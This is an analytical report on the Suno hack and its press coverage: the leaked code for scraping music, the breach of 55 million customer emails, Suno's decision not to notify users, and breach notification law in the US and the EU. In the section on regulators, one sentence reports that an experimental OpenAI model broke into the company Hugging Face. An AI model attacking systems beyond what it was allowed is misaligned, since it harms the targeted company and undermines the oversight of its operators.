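404 Media is the only news outlet reported to have seen Suno's code. More than a dozen others covered the story, but they took almost everything they reported about the code from 404 Media's article, so the number of articles is a poor measure of how well the story has been confirmed.

### From 15 to 22 July

404 Media published its article on Wednesday 15 July 2026. MusicRadar wrote that the hacker "reached out" to the site, while 404 Media wrote only that the hacker had shared data with it. The site was an obvious place to take such material because, as Music Business Worldwide pointed out, it had already reported that the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI video company Runway scraped YouTube for training data. The Nvidia article led to a class action in 2025.

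TechCrunch and Engadget covered the story the same day. Engadget reprinted Suno's statement that it had discovered the incident in November 2025 and decided not to notify customers individually. Several later reports from other outlets did not include both facts.

The music press followed on 16 July with Paste Magazine's *Suno hack reveals millions of songs from YouTube, Genius, and Deezer* (2026), Nialler9's *Suno hack alleges the AI music generator scraped Youtube* and an article by Ross in the dance-music magazine Mixmag. Mixmag's Asian site republished Ross's article with the date 19 July, so it can be mistaken for a second report. By 17 July the story had reached Chinese readers through *歌曲生成平台Suno部分源码泄露，被发现全网爬取数百万歌曲训练AI* (2026), an article on the technology news site IT之家.

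A second round of coverage began on 20 July, when Have I Been Pwned listed more than 55 million email addresses from Suno. TechCrunch reported on the customer data the next day, and the security press followed. These reports were mainly about customers, with a paragraph or two on music, the reverse of the first round.

### What the other outlets added

Music Business Worldwide, a trade publication for the record industry, added the most. It compared Suno's 2024 remark to the court about paywalls with the list, which included Deezer and Pond5. It also reported Jamendo's lawsuit and the labels' pending request to add recordings to their case.

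Its headline described the code as "potentially strengthening" that case. This is probably an overstatement, because the code was new mainly to the public. The labels already had Suno's written answers and the results of their experts' inspection.

Most of the other additions were background. *Suno Hack Reveals Platform Reportedly Scraped 'Decades' Worth Of Music* (Jenke, 2026), published on 16 July by the Australian site The Music, connected the hack with an investigation The Atlantic had published a month earlier. The Atlantic's reporter, Alex Reisner, had found four music datasets that AI developers were sharing, the largest with 12 million songs. The datasets included songs by AC/DC, Midnight Oil and other Australian acts. The day before Jenke's article appeared, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had said that "not everything produced in Australia is up for grabs".

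Two reports added background that did not come from the hacked files. Ross mentioned that Warner was asking a US court that week to dismiss a musicians' union's lawsuit over Warner's AI deal. IT之家 reported that Suno's users generate more than seven million songs a day.

### One reading of the code

Every specific figure these outlets gave for the size of Suno's datasets also appears in 404 Media's article. Some outlets also made mistakes that could only have come from that article. 404 Media listed the International Music Score Library Project alongside "the stock music libraries Pond5, Jamendo, Freesound", so a reader could easily take it for another stock library. Ross and Jenke both called it one, which is wrong. The comments in the code give only an abbreviation, so the description must have come from 404 Media's sentence. That sentence ends with podcasts, and IT之家 misread it as saying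 that Pond5, Jamendo and Freesound were podcast content.

The outlets also differed in how firmly they stated the main finding, though they had the same evidence. Paste Magazine repeated as fact that the hack confirms the RIAA's accusation about YouTube, while Music Business Worldwide attributed this to 404 Media. ArtistDirect's *Suno Hack Exposes Massive Scraping of YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* (2026), published on 17 July, said only that the code "appears to support" the claim.

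None of the coverage describes a public copy of the source code. 404 Media is the only known recipient of the files, although many articles call them "leaked". It quoted some comments and described other parts. Other reporters can't check the quotations against the files or look for details that 404 Media did not mention, such as the number of files in the Deezer dataset.

The customer data leaked, and Have I Been Pwned obtained a copy but does not name the supplier in its entry. The security press gave few details about how the data leaked. Kovacs wrote in the subheading of his SecurityWeek article, *Suno, Paidwork Data Breaches Affect Tens of Millions of Accounts*, that hackers had leaked data from both Suno and Paidwork, a site where people do small jobs for pay. He described an 11 GB Paidwork database that somebody had leaked the week before, but nothing similar for Suno.

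404 Media reported, on the hacker's word, that the hacker could access information on hundreds of thousands of customers, and Engadget and Ross repeated this. Have I Been Pwned later examined the customer data and counted 55.3 million email addresses. No second outlet has examined the code in the same way, so a mistake in 404 Media's reading of it would be much harder to catch.

### Errors in the coverage

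Several outlets got the date of the hack wrong or left it out. The headline of a second ArtistDirect article, *Suno AI Scraped Over Two Million Songs in 2023-24 Hack* (2026), dates the break-in to 2023-24, which is apparently when Suno's engineers wrote the code. The body of the article gives the correct month, November 2025, but says the breach revealed Suno's methods then, when the public learned of them eight months later.

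TechRadar's *Suno trained its AI on millions of songs from YouTube Music* called it a "new hack" and didn't mention that the break-in happened in November 2025, so a reader would assume it had just happened. Ross also left out the month. The omission matters because a reader who thinks the hack was new cannot know that Suno had kept quiet about it since the previous year.

Sources also disagree about when the news came out. The OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, is dated 11 July, four days before 404 Media's article. The OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated. According to Music Business Worldwide, a customer who sued Suno dated the first public reporting to 20 July, which is the day of the Have I Been Pwned listing and five days too late. IT之家 dated 404 Media's article to 16 July, which may be right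 in local time. China is 12 hours ahead of New York in summer, so anything published in New York after noon on 15 July came out on 16 July in China.

Another common error was to describe clips as songs. TechRadar called the two million YouTube Music clips tracks, and ArtistDirect called them songs in its headline. Most of them probably were whole songs, but the same song can appear on YouTube Music several times, on an album, a single and a compilation, so the number of different songs could be well below two million. Ross's headline phrase "millions of songs" is safer as a description of everything Suno took, which includes eight other datasets. Nialler9 understated the total as "tens of thousands of hours" of music, when the nine datasets come to hundreds of thousands.

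The errors about customer data could have done more harm. ArtistDirect wrote on 17 July that Suno had confirmed that "no payment data was compromised". Suno's claim was narrower, that it has no access to customers' full card numbers in Stripe. The stolen Stripe records included partial card details. A customer who believed ArtistDirect would have had less reason to suspect an email that mentioned a real purchase.

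Kovacs's subheading includes passwords among the data hackers leaked from "the two platforms". Paidwork's data contained scrambled passwords, but Have I Been Pwned lists none for Suno.

CPO Magazine wrote that Suno had not acknowledged the breach, but Suno had done so in its statement to 404 Media. The magazine may have meant that Suno had not published anything about the breach itself. TechCrunch found no mention of it on Suno's website when it looked. Paste Magazine misquoted Suno's 2024 court filing, writing "music films" instead of "music files". It also presented the sentence as Suno's view of what fair use allows, when Suno was describing what it had trained on.

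### Framing and public reaction

TechRadar reported that most people commenting online were not surprised, including a Reddit user who wrote that "this is literally what every LLM in existence has done" (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). The article's headline gives a misleading impression of this reaction. It says that critics "have branded it 'staggering theft'", a phrase that comes from one other Reddit user.

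Other outlets treated the legal question as settled. Cyber Daily's *Suno data breach affecting 55m users* (2026), published on 22 July, used the word "illegally" in its headline to describe Suno's scraping of songs. The OECD entry classifies the case as an incident, meaning that harm has already occurred, partly on the grounds that the training violated intellectual property rights. Suno and the labels are fighting in court over whether it did so under US law. The Verge's *Suno snatched millions of songs from YouTube, Genius, and Deezer* has an equally blunt headline, but its picture caption is a question: "So when is fair use actually just stealing?"

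Engadget's report was hostile in tone, introducing Suno as an app that "vomits out soulless audio", but it was careful. It gave the correct month of the breach, attributed the hacker's claims to the hacker and printed Suno's defence at length.

On Slashdot, a technology discussion site that posted extracts from 404 Media's article on 15 July, one reader said the news was no surprise. Others argued about whether Suno had done anything wrong. One wrote that AI is no different from human songwriters, who are influenced by every song they have ever heard. Another, replying to a similar comparison, said that scale makes the difference, because a person who listens to a lot of music can't then produce millions of songs on demand. The same commenter pointed out that people may buy a knife but not a nuclear weapon. A third thought YouTube had no grounds to complain, because it owed some of its early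 success to users who uploaded copyrighted material. The thread was short and its readers were technology enthusiasts, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public thought.

The musicians' objections in these articles mostly predate the hack. Paste Magazine cited the singer SZA and the producer Kenneth Blume, who had spoken out against the use of their music in AI training. SZA had said she was "certain" that AI companies had used even some of her unreleased songs. MusicRadar quoted an open letter from Say No To Suno, a campaign an artists' coalition started in February 2026. The letter accused Suno of building its business "on our backs".

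### The companies named in the code

It is not clear how the scraped platforms responded. Music Business Worldwide named YouTube, Deezer, Genius, Pond5 and the proxy company Bright Data in its article on the code, but quoted no reply from any of them and did not say whether it had asked for one. They may have commented elsewhere. Jamendo had already made its position clear in its lawsuit.

Deezer was already limiting the reach of Suno's songs on its service when 404 Media reported that Suno had a dataset with Deezer's name on it. Deezer says it tagged more than 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and removed fully AI-generated music from its recommendations. It says its detection tool identifies tracks from generators such as Suno and Udio with 99.8% accuracy.

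Replies from YouTube and Bright Data would be the most useful, because either company may have records of Suno's requests. Those records could show, independently of the hacker's files, how much audio Suno downloaded and when it stopped.

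## The customer records and Suno's decision not to notify users

The hacker told 404 Media that they had accessed the records of hundreds of thousands of customers. Five days after 404 Media's report, Have I Been Pwned listed 55,282,226 unique email addresses from the breach, at least 55 times as many.

Nobody has explained the difference. The hacker may never have counted the records, or may have meant only paying customers. The first number came from the hacker and the second from Have I Been Pwned. The large jump in a few days therefore doesn't show that Suno rushed its investigation or could not see what was happening on its own systems, the two explanations that Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock suggested in *55M Impacted by Suno Data Breach* (Alger, 2026). Suno has never published a figure, and it may have known about all 55 million addresses since November 2025. That would reflect better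 on its investigators but make the decision to tell nobody harder to defend.

### How Have I Been Pwned checks a dataset

Troy Hunt, who runs the service, gets much of his data from people who collect and trade stolen records. In a blog post, *There is a serious lack of corporate responsibility during breach disclosures*, he reprinted his standard email to the companies concerned. In the email, he tells the company that he has data apparently taken from its site and offers it a chance to respond before he alerts his subscribers. It is not known whether he wrote to Suno or got an answer. In early August 2026, the field in his Suno record for a link to the company's own disclosure was empty.

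The analysis starts with a program that extracts every email address from the files, notes which file each came from and counts the unique ones. A total as exact as 55,282,226 comes from this kind of count. Looking through the files can also expose a fake. Hunt's August 2026 article *A cautionary tale about data breach claims, verification and Carhartt* describes a supposed breach at the clothing company Carhartt. The customer files followed the layout of a standard test for retail databases, which is a warning sign because such tests normally use invented customers. Hunt has also described entering addresses from a dataset on the company's password-reset page, which often reveals whether an account exists, and asking subscribers who appear in the data whether their details are correct.

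Hunt marked the Suno data as verified, though the entry doesn't describe how it was checked. He applied none of his separate labels for fabricated data, spam lists or logs from password-stealing malware. Verification matters because somebody could pass off a list of addresses from older breaches as a new one. According to Music Business Worldwide, only about 24% of the addresses had appeared in earlier breaches known to the service. The other 42 million or so were new to it, so nobody could have assembled the list from those breaches alone.

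The count is of email addresses, so it may differ from the number of people affected. Suno limits how many songs a free user can make in a day, so some people will have opened several accounts with different addresses. The count also leaves out customers who gave only a phone number. Suno had passed 100 million users by July 2026 but was smaller in November 2025, so the stolen list may have included most of the accounts that existed then.

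### What was in the records

For most people in the dataset, an email address is the only stolen information mentioned in Have I Been Pwned's *Suno Data Breach* (2026), the public page for the breach. The hacker also got phone numbers for some people who had used them to sign up, but the page does not give a count. Have I Been Pwned may falsely reassure anyone who signed up by phone alone, because a search for their email address would not find their Suno account.

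The hack exposed far more information about a much smaller group of users. The dataset contains tens of thousands of Stripe records, which include customers' names, physical addresses and purchase amounts, as well as the type, expiry date and last four digits of their cards. With fewer than 100,000 of these records, they amount to less than 0.2% of the number of email addresses. The number of people affected could be smaller than the number of records, because a monthly subscriber makes twelve purchases a year.

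Suno has since reported more than 2 million paying subscribers, so the Stripe records probably leave out most people who had ever paid. This is weak evidence that the hacker found a partial copy on Suno's systems and did not have full access to its Stripe account. But a hacker with full access might also have been interrupted or lost interest before copying everything.

The listing includes no passwords, full card numbers, card security codes, songs or prompts. The public page still shows the service's standard advice to change the affected password, which could make readers think that passwords had leaked. Mozilla Monitor, which uses data from Have I Been Pwned, correctly tells users that the breach did not expose passwords and suggests that they watch their card statements and consider asking for a new card.

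### What somebody could do with the data

The main danger is phishing, in which a criminal poses as a company to get a password or card number. An email address from the Suno list is more useful for this than a random one because the sender knows the recipient has probably used Suno. A message about a copyright complaint against the recipient's songs would seem plausible to many users because Suno is often in the news over copyright. Phone numbers allow the same trick by text message.

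The Stripe records make phishing much easier. CPO Magazine pointed out that a fake email can refer to real transactions and amounts, which makes people more likely to give up their card details. A customer has little reason to doubt a message that includes their name, what they paid, and the last four digits of a card that really is about to expire. The usual advice to look for a generic greeting or wrong details would not help.

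Criminals have also used partial card numbers to impersonate customers. In 2012 hackers took over the Apple account of Mat Honan, a Wired journalist, by giving Apple's phone support his billing address and the last four digits of his card as proof of identity. The Stripe records contain both. Apple suspended password resets by phone after the attack, and companies are generally more careful now, but some call centres still ask for these details.

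Direct card fraud is a smaller risk. A shop can't charge a card with only four digits and an expiry date, so a thief would first have to get the rest of the number from the customer or from another breach.

None of the reports on the breach describes a phishing campaign that used Suno's data. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because a victim would rarely know where the sender had found their address, and from November to July Suno's users did not know there had been a breach.

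### What Suno has said

Suno gave its first public account of the incident in its statement of 15 July, which Engadget printed in full. The company called the incident "limited" and said it had "primarily involved outdated source code". It said it had investigated immediately and verified that "no sensitive personal information was compromised". Suno said it had decided that individual notifications were "not warranted under applicable privacy laws" because of "the limited nature of the customer information believed to be involved".

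Suno's statement describes the kind of customer data taken, not the amount, so the figure of 55 million does not disprove it. Email addresses are a limited kind of information however many are taken. Several reports nevertheless implied that the figure contradicted the statement. CyberInsider's *Data breach at AI music service Suno exposed 55 million accounts*, for example, put the word "limited" in quotation marks in a heading and followed Suno's account with a "However". Suno also never said that the hacker had taken only code. It used the word "primarily", and the last sentence of its statement refers to customer information.

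"Sensitive" also has a narrower meaning in law than in conversation. California's privacy act defines "sensitive personal information" to include government identity numbers, health data, and card numbers together with any code needed to use them. Nothing in the Have I Been Pwned listing clearly falls into that category. If Suno's lawyers had this definition in mind, the sentence is defensible.

Suno's statement is still a poor description of what happened. Somebody who read on 15 July that a limited incident had mainly involved old code would not have guessed that the hacker had also got tens of millions of email addresses and some customers' home addresses. Suno either knew this and chose words that hid it, or did not know and had no basis for saying it had "verified" anything about the customer data. The phrase "believed to be involved" suggests Suno was not completely certain.

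TechCrunch reported the 55 million figure on 21 July. According to Teiss, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, did not respond to a request for comment. After the article appeared, a Suno spokesperson, Rachel Racusen, confirmed that a security incident had occurred in November 2025 and did not dispute the number. *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users* (Varvaris, 2026) took this as confirmation of the extent of the breach. That goes too far, because a company may also leave a number undisputed when it has not finished checking it or does not want to be quoted on it.

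Suno changed its wording after a customer sued it on 24 July. Interspace Music's *Suno Sued Over Data Breach Affecting 55.3 Million Users* has the longest version of the new statement. Suno still says the incident "primarily involved outdated source code", but now adds that it involved "a limited amount of information associated with certain users". The new statement omits Suno's earlier claim that no sensitive personal information was compromised, as well as its argument about privacy laws. Suno may have dropped the first claim because it no longer believed it, or because a lawyer thought it unwise to repeat while customers were suing over the same data.

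"Certain users" is the least helpful phrase in either statement because most readers would take it to mean a small group. It is technically true of 55 million people if other users were unaffected. If Suno meant only the customers with Stripe records, it left out nearly everyone in the dataset.

The new statement also reassured customers that Suno does not store full card details or collect bank account details, though nobody had reported that it did. The outside expert's audit was a more useful addition, but Suno did not name the expert, give a date or publish any results. The date matters because an expert who confirmed the findings in November 2025 would have given Suno independent support for its decision at the time, while one hired in July 2026 could only check the decision afterwards.

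### Whether Suno has told its users since

There is no sign that Suno has notified the affected users. Customers whose records were in the hacker's sample told 404 Media in July that they had heard nothing from Suno. TechCrunch asked for a copy of any notice Suno had sent to users and did not get one. On 29 July, Complete Music Update wrote that Suno had never formally alerted users. Rescana's September review found no notice either, and no later report mentions one.

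Suno could have written privately to a few people, such as those with Stripe records, without the press finding out. But it could then have simply said so to the reporters who asked and to the customers who were suing it for staying silent.

### What the notification laws require

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to tell people about a breach. All 50 states have their own laws, and the one that applies usually depends on where the customer lives. Many of these laws cover only certain kinds of data. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data, but its notification duties depend on how much risk the breach creates.

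| Law | What triggers the duty | Who must be told | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, chapter 93H | A resident's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state ID number, or an account or card number that would permit access to a financial account | The resident, the attorney general and the state's consumer affairs office | As soon as practicable |
| California, Civil Code section 1798.82 | A name together with an item from a longer list, which includes government ID numbers, medical and biometric data, and card numbers with any code needed to use them; or an email address with a password or security answer that opens an account | The resident, and the attorney general if the notice goes to more than 500 residents | Without unreasonable delay; since January 2026, within 30 days |
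| GDPR, Article 33 | Any breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection regulator | Within 72 hours if feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk | The people themselves | Without undue delay |

For nearly all of the 55 million users, the hacker got only an email address. A typical example is someone who signed up by email and tried Suno once for free. Massachusetts law does not require Suno to notify that person, because an email address is not on the state's list of data that requires notice and the dataset does not contain their name. California law does count email addresses, but only when the hacker also has the password or the answer to a security question. Suno's reading of US law is therefore right for these users, at least in the two states that matter most to it.

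A subscriber with a Stripe record is a closer case. The hacker has their name, which meets the first half of the test in both states, so the result depends on the card details. Massachusetts is stricter here, because a card number can count even without its security code. But the number must be one "that would permit access to a resident's financial account", and four digits out of 16 don't permit that. California requires both the number and the code, and the hacker has neither in full. The expiry date does not help meet either test, since it is useless without the number. The home address and list of purchases don't count in either state, although many people would mind losing them more than the last four digits of a card.

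Some states, such as Ohio, explicitly exclude shortened card numbers. Ohio's law treats a card number as redacted, and so outside the definition, if no more than its last four digits are readable. Massachusetts and California have no such provision, so a lawyer for the customers could argue that a partial number, combined with an address and an expiry date, is enough in practice to get into some accounts, as it was in Honan's case. That argument would be hard to win because both statutes refer to the number itself.

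CybersecAsia reported that security observers had criticised Suno's position because many US laws typically require disclosure when a breach exposes personally identifiable information. The legal definitions of that term in Massachusetts and California exclude most of the data Suno lost, even though names and home addresses are personally identifiable in the ordinary sense.

The number of victims has little bearing on whether a company must notify them. ClaimDepot's *Too Lost Data Breach Exposes SSNs and Other PII of 3,206 Users* covers a breach at Too Lost, which distributes artists' music to streaming services. The company wrote to the people affected and reported the breach to authorities in Massachusetts, where 68 of them lived. It had to notify those 68 because the stolen data included Social Security, driver's licence and passport numbers. Suno could lose a far longer list of customers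 without having to notify those in Massachusetts, if the list contained no such numbers.

### Why Europe is harder for Suno

If the same two people lived in Paris, the GDPR would apply, because it covers companies outside the European Union that offer services to people there. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which usually includes an email address. Both people would therefore have had personal data exposed, and Suno would have two separate duties to consider.

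The duty to tell the regulator has the lower threshold. A company must report a breach unless the breach is unlikely to create a risk for anyone, so the company must show that reporting is unnecessary. Suno had to assess the risk from the whole breach. People who had only an email address exposed face a small risk, but the names and addresses of tens of thousands of others could be used in convincing fake emails. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, a company may have to tell the regulator even about a marketing email that accidentally shows its recipients one another's addresses, if it affects a large number of people. A hacker obtaining 55 million addresses seems at least as serious.

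Suno says it identified the incident in November 2025, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would have passed by 3 December at the latest. Suno could argue that the deadline was later, because the 72 hours start when a company becomes aware that a breach involved personal data. But Suno also says it investigated immediately and reached a view about the customer information, and a company can report what it knows and add the rest later.

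A company with a main establishment in the European Economic Area can usually report a data breach to one lead regulator. According to the EDPB's *How to notify a data breach to your DPA?*, a company without one has to notify the authority in every country where affected people live. If Suno has no such establishment, a list of 55 million addresses from around the world could easily require a report in all 30 countries of the area. The United Kingdom has its own version of the rules and its own regulator.

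Suno may have done all of this. Its July statement refers only to "individual notifications", and European regulators do not normally publish the reports they receive, so outsiders can't tell whether Suno filed any. This is the most important unknown in the legal side of the breach. If Suno did report to European regulators in 2025, its legal position in Europe is reasonably strong. If it did not, its remark about "applicable privacy laws" covers only the duty to notify individuals, which it could most easily avoid, and omits the duty to report to regulators, which it probably had.

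The duty to tell customers themselves applies only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The exposure of an email address alone would rarely meet that test. A regulator could reasonably decide either way about customers whose Stripe records were taken, because the details make targeted fraud easier but don't let the thief take money directly.

The largest possible fine for breaking either duty is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Two percent of Suno's annual revenue was about $6 million in early 2026, so the €10 million limit would have applied. Actual fines can be far smaller. Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026), a law firm's summary of regulators' decisions, describes an Irish bank that paid €250,000 for poor security around a series of breaches and €27,500 for reporting late.

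Suno's location does not protect it either. The French regulator, CNIL, fined Mobius Solutions, a company with no establishment in the EU, €1 million over its handling of data for Deezer. CNIL's *Data breach* explains that the single lead authority arrangement did not apply to such a company, so CNIL could itself judge the company's activities in France.

### Was silence reasonable?

Suno's case for not notifying users is better than most of the coverage allowed. Legislators in Massachusetts and California listed specific kinds of data because thieves can use them to take out a loan or empty an account, and because a notice is most useful when the reader can act on it. Someone who learns that their Social Security number has leaked can freeze their credit, but someone who learns that their email address has leaked can only be a bit more suspicious of their email, as everybody should be already.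 Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs, whom Alger also quoted, described customers as having "considerable breach fatigue" after so many notices, and advised people to assume that much of their information is already out. Another 55 million emails would have added to that fatigue and given criminals a genuine Suno security notice to copy.

This argument works well for people who lost only an email address, but badly for those whose Stripe records were taken. They had a specific reason to distrust messages about their purchases and no way of knowing it. Suno could have notified these tens of thousands of people at almost no cost and without sending notices to everyone else. Its stated reason, that the data was limited, does not distinguish between the two groups.

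Other companies disclosed breaches of fairly ordinary data in the same months. On 26 November 2025, the day after Have I Been Pwned's date for the Suno break-in, OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), about an intrusion at one of its suppliers. The exposed data included names and email addresses but no passwords or payment details, and OpenAI wrote to all the affected users it had identified.

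SoundCloud, a music streaming service, is an even closer comparison. Hackers took the email addresses and public profile information of about a fifth of its users, and the company posted a notice on its website in December 2025, as TechRadar's *Soundcloud confirms data breach* reported. SoundCloud's estimate came to roughly 28 million people, close to the 29.8 million accounts that Have I Been Pwned later counted, according to TechRadar's *Confirmed*. The comparison isn't perfect, because the hackers tried to extort SoundCloud and then released the data, so the company may have expected the news to come out anyway. Still, its users knew within weeks roughly how many accounts were involved and what the hackers had taken, while Suno's users learned both from Troy Hunt.

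Slow disclosure is common. In *1000 data breaches later, the disclosure lag is worse than ever*, Hunt (2026) criticised the cruise company Carnival for taking 43 days to tell customers about a breach. Companies often explain such delays by saying that they first need to work out what the thieves took. Suno can't use that explanation, because it says it finished its assessment and decided not to notify users. In an interview on The CyberWire's podcast *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson* (2025), Hunt described three days as something of a gold standard for telling people. He thought the biggest obstacle was that companies do not put their customers first, whatever their notices say.

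The decision also looked worse by July 2026, when the data was circulating publicly. In November 2025, Suno could hope that only one hacker had a copy and would do nothing with it. The risk to customers was now clearly higher than the one Suno had assessed, so its original judgement, even if correct, no longer settled whether to notify them. State laws would still not have required a notice, since the types of data had not changed. But the GDPR's tests depend on risk, so Suno had good reason to apply them again. It has not said whether it did.

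### Regulators

As of early December 2026, no regulator was publicly known to have opened an inquiry into the breach. One may have done so privately, because regulators often ask questions for months before announcing anything.

In the US, state attorneys general would be most likely to act. They often investigate large breaches together, and *Data Breaches*, a page from their national association (NAAG), lists Uber among the companies that have settled with them. Uber waited a year to disclose a 2016 breach that exposed data on 57 million riders and drivers, and paid $148 million to settle. The case is only a partial precedent for Suno, because the attorneys general based their complaint about the missing notices on the driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers, which are on the states' lists of data that requires notice. The names, email addresses and phone numbers of everyone else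 would have been a much weaker basis.

The Uber case also shows how Suno's position could fail. If the stolen files contain even a few Social Security numbers or complete card numbers, Suno should have notified the people they belong to in 2025. Nothing in the Have I Been Pwned listing suggests this, but the listing describes the dataset that Hunt received, and the hacker may have taken more. An attorney general could also use the state's general ban on deceptive business practices instead of the notification law, by arguing that Suno's statements about the breach misled its customers.

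States have questioned AI companies about security. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states sought answers about an experimental OpenAI model that had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The states may have taken up that incident and not Suno's partly because an AI system attacking a company is a more novel problem than stolen customer records.

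Under Article 34 of the GDPR, a European regulator that finds a breach poses a high risk can order the company to tell the people affected, even if the company has already decided that it doesn't need to. Customers would probably care more about such an order than about a fine.

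## How Suno answered the disclosures about scraping

Suno has not publicly denied taking music from any site on the leaked list. When 404 Media asked about the code in July 2026, a spokesperson said that Suno had trained on "publicly available" music, that the stolen code was outdated, and that Suno designs its models to make original songs. Only the first claim concerns where the recordings came from, and it is consistent with everything in the code. Suno was more specific in court, where it had to respond to the labels' allegations one by one.

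### What "publicly available" means

According to Music Business Worldwide, the spokesperson said Suno had trained its models on "publicly available music files and related metadata" from third-party websites, as it had already stated in filings and disclosures. YouTube, Deezer and Genius all fit that description, but the statement neither confirms nor rules out any of them.

In its court answer of 1 September 2026, Suno admits that it got training audio from YouTube and also describes its recordings as coming from "publicly available sources". Suno therefore seems to call music publicly available if anyone can play it, even if the website tries to prevent downloads. By that definition, the July statement is true of YouTube and is closer to a vague admission than to a denial.

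A company can openly download "publicly available" data and still break its licence by using it in ways the licence doesn't allow. Jamendo alleges that Suno trained on a dataset licensed only for non-commercial academic research.

Suno also distinguishes between playing a song and keeping a copy when the songs are its own. Its August 2026 terms of service forbid users to obtain songs except through its download feature, ruling out methods such as "recording or stream ripping", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone who can play a song may also keep a copy. It does not contradict Suno's legal defence, however, because breaking a website's terms is not the same as breaking the anti-circumvention rule.

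### Whether Suno respected paywalls

Suno told the court in 2024 that it had collected its music while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". The published parts of the July statement do not repeat this claim. The leaked list made it harder to believe because it included Deezer and Pond5, which charge for access.

In its California disclosure for speech models, Suno explains that respecting paywalls means not creating login credentials to get training data from websites that require them. If Suno followed the same rule for music, it could take anything a visitor can reach without an account, but it could not sign up to Deezer to record songs. The rule does not exclude using an account that an employee already had.

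Even under that rule, Suno could have taken free samples from Deezer and Pond5, since stock libraries usually let customers hear a track before buying it. It could have taken lyrics from Genius, but not the tracks that Music Business Worldwide says Apple Music subscribers can play through the site. The files 404 Media saw do not show which route Suno took.

The leaked list is a good reason to doubt the 2024 claim but doesn't disprove it. Suno could remove much of the doubt by explaining how it obtained the Deezer and Pond5 audio, but it has not done so publicly.

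YouTube could also be a problem for Suno's claim, although it is free to use. The labels argue that YouTube's rolling cipher controls access to the music. If they are right, the cipher is arguably one of the protections Suno meant by "and the like", and Suno did not abide by it.

### The outdated code

Calling the code outdated addresses security concerns, since old code is less useful than current code to an attacker looking for weaknesses in Suno's systems or a competitor trying to copy its product. But the code's age has no bearing on whether Suno scraped the sites named in it. If anything, the spokesperson's remark that the code is "no longer in use" supports the leak, because it implies that Suno once used it. Suno has not said when it stopped using the code or whether a newer scraping program replaced it.

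This defence became stronger on 9 September, when Suno launched v6 and, according to its chief product officer, Brody, retired the older models. The old code is relevant to Suno's current products mainly if v6 learned from the models it replaced.

### "Original Creation, By Design"

*Suno Hack and Audio Scraping*, a blog post that quotes the spokesperson at length, describes several restrictions on models and users for which Suno uses this slogan. Suno does not use artist names as a category of training metadata. Its filters block prompts that name specific artists, songs or albums, and stop users from uploading lyrics or recordings that match existing works.

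Brody made the claim about artist names before the hack was disclosed, in a LinkedIn post on 11 June 2026, according to AI Musicpreneur, a website about AI music.

Leaving out names probably makes imitation harder. A song generator learns to connect words in a description with sounds in a recording. If no description of a Beatles song contains the word "Beatles", the model has no direct way to learn what a request for a Beatles song means. But the model still learns from the recording, and a user can describe the sound without naming the band. In 2024, the labels got close imitations of famous songs by supplying lyrics, an era and a style.

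The phrase "as a category" also means that Suno could have no field for the artist's name but still have names in its lyrics or in longer descriptions of songs. That would be one reason to filter names out of prompts as well.

Some evidence suggests that the restrictions do not always work. Independent musicians led by the country singer Tony Justice are suing Suno, and their complaint lists roughly 100 Suno songs that they say replicate or resemble other people's music. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno* reports that they also cite remarks by Shulman that the model can already replicate real artists' vocals and songs. None of the 100 examples resembles the plaintiffs' own work, but Judge Saylor found it plausible that Suno's model had produced songs substantially similar to the plaintiffs' and left proof for later in the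 case.

If they hold up, a hundred examples show that imitation is possible, but not how common it is. Suno's users make millions of songs a day, and it is unclear how many attempts it took to get the examples.

Filters limit what users can make, so even perfect ones would not settle the questions about the code, which concern what Suno copied to build the model. The best argument for mentioning filters is about whether the copying was lawful, rather than whether it happened. They could help Suno's fair-use defence, which depends partly on whether its songs replace the originals in the market.

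### The California disclosure

The spokesperson also referred to the training-data disclosure that Suno had published under California's Assembly Bill 2013. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe the data they train on, including the sources or owners of their datasets and when they collected the data.

The law does not clearly require a list of websites. Parker, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, notes that it requires only "high-level" information, does not define that term and has no compliance mechanism. Officials and private parties may be able to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, according to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary. Private parties would have to show the kind of harm the Unfair Competition Law requires.

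Suno has separate disclosures for speech and music. On 2 December 2026, the music disclosure listed content from users, information about their activity, licensed content, and text descriptions produced by large language models. Suno also listed publicly available instrument samples, but said these were for a non-music model. The disclosure did not mention YouTube, Deezer, Genius, Pond5 or any other site in the leaked code, and had no general category that would include them, such as "third-party websites".

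This account of how Suno built its music models cannot be complete. According to the disclosure, Suno began collecting data in 2023 and started using it shortly afterwards. Suno did not release its first test version until July 2023, and it made its deal with Warner more than two years later, so it could not have built its early models mainly from users' songs and licensed music. It has told the court that it used tens of millions of recordings from public sources.

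The most likely explanation is that Suno rewrote the disclosure for v6 and kept the old dates. The page is marked "Edited", and the spokesperson's July description of the music data closely matches the speech disclosure, which suggests that the music disclosure had similar wording then. If so, the current version may be a fair summary of the data for v6, but readers would not learn from it that Suno had ever trained on audio from YouTube.

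Suno could easily have been more specific about its older models, because its engineers had sorted the data by source and recorded the hours for each source. But it had reasons not to name websites, since the law does not clearly require it and each name could lead to another lawsuit.

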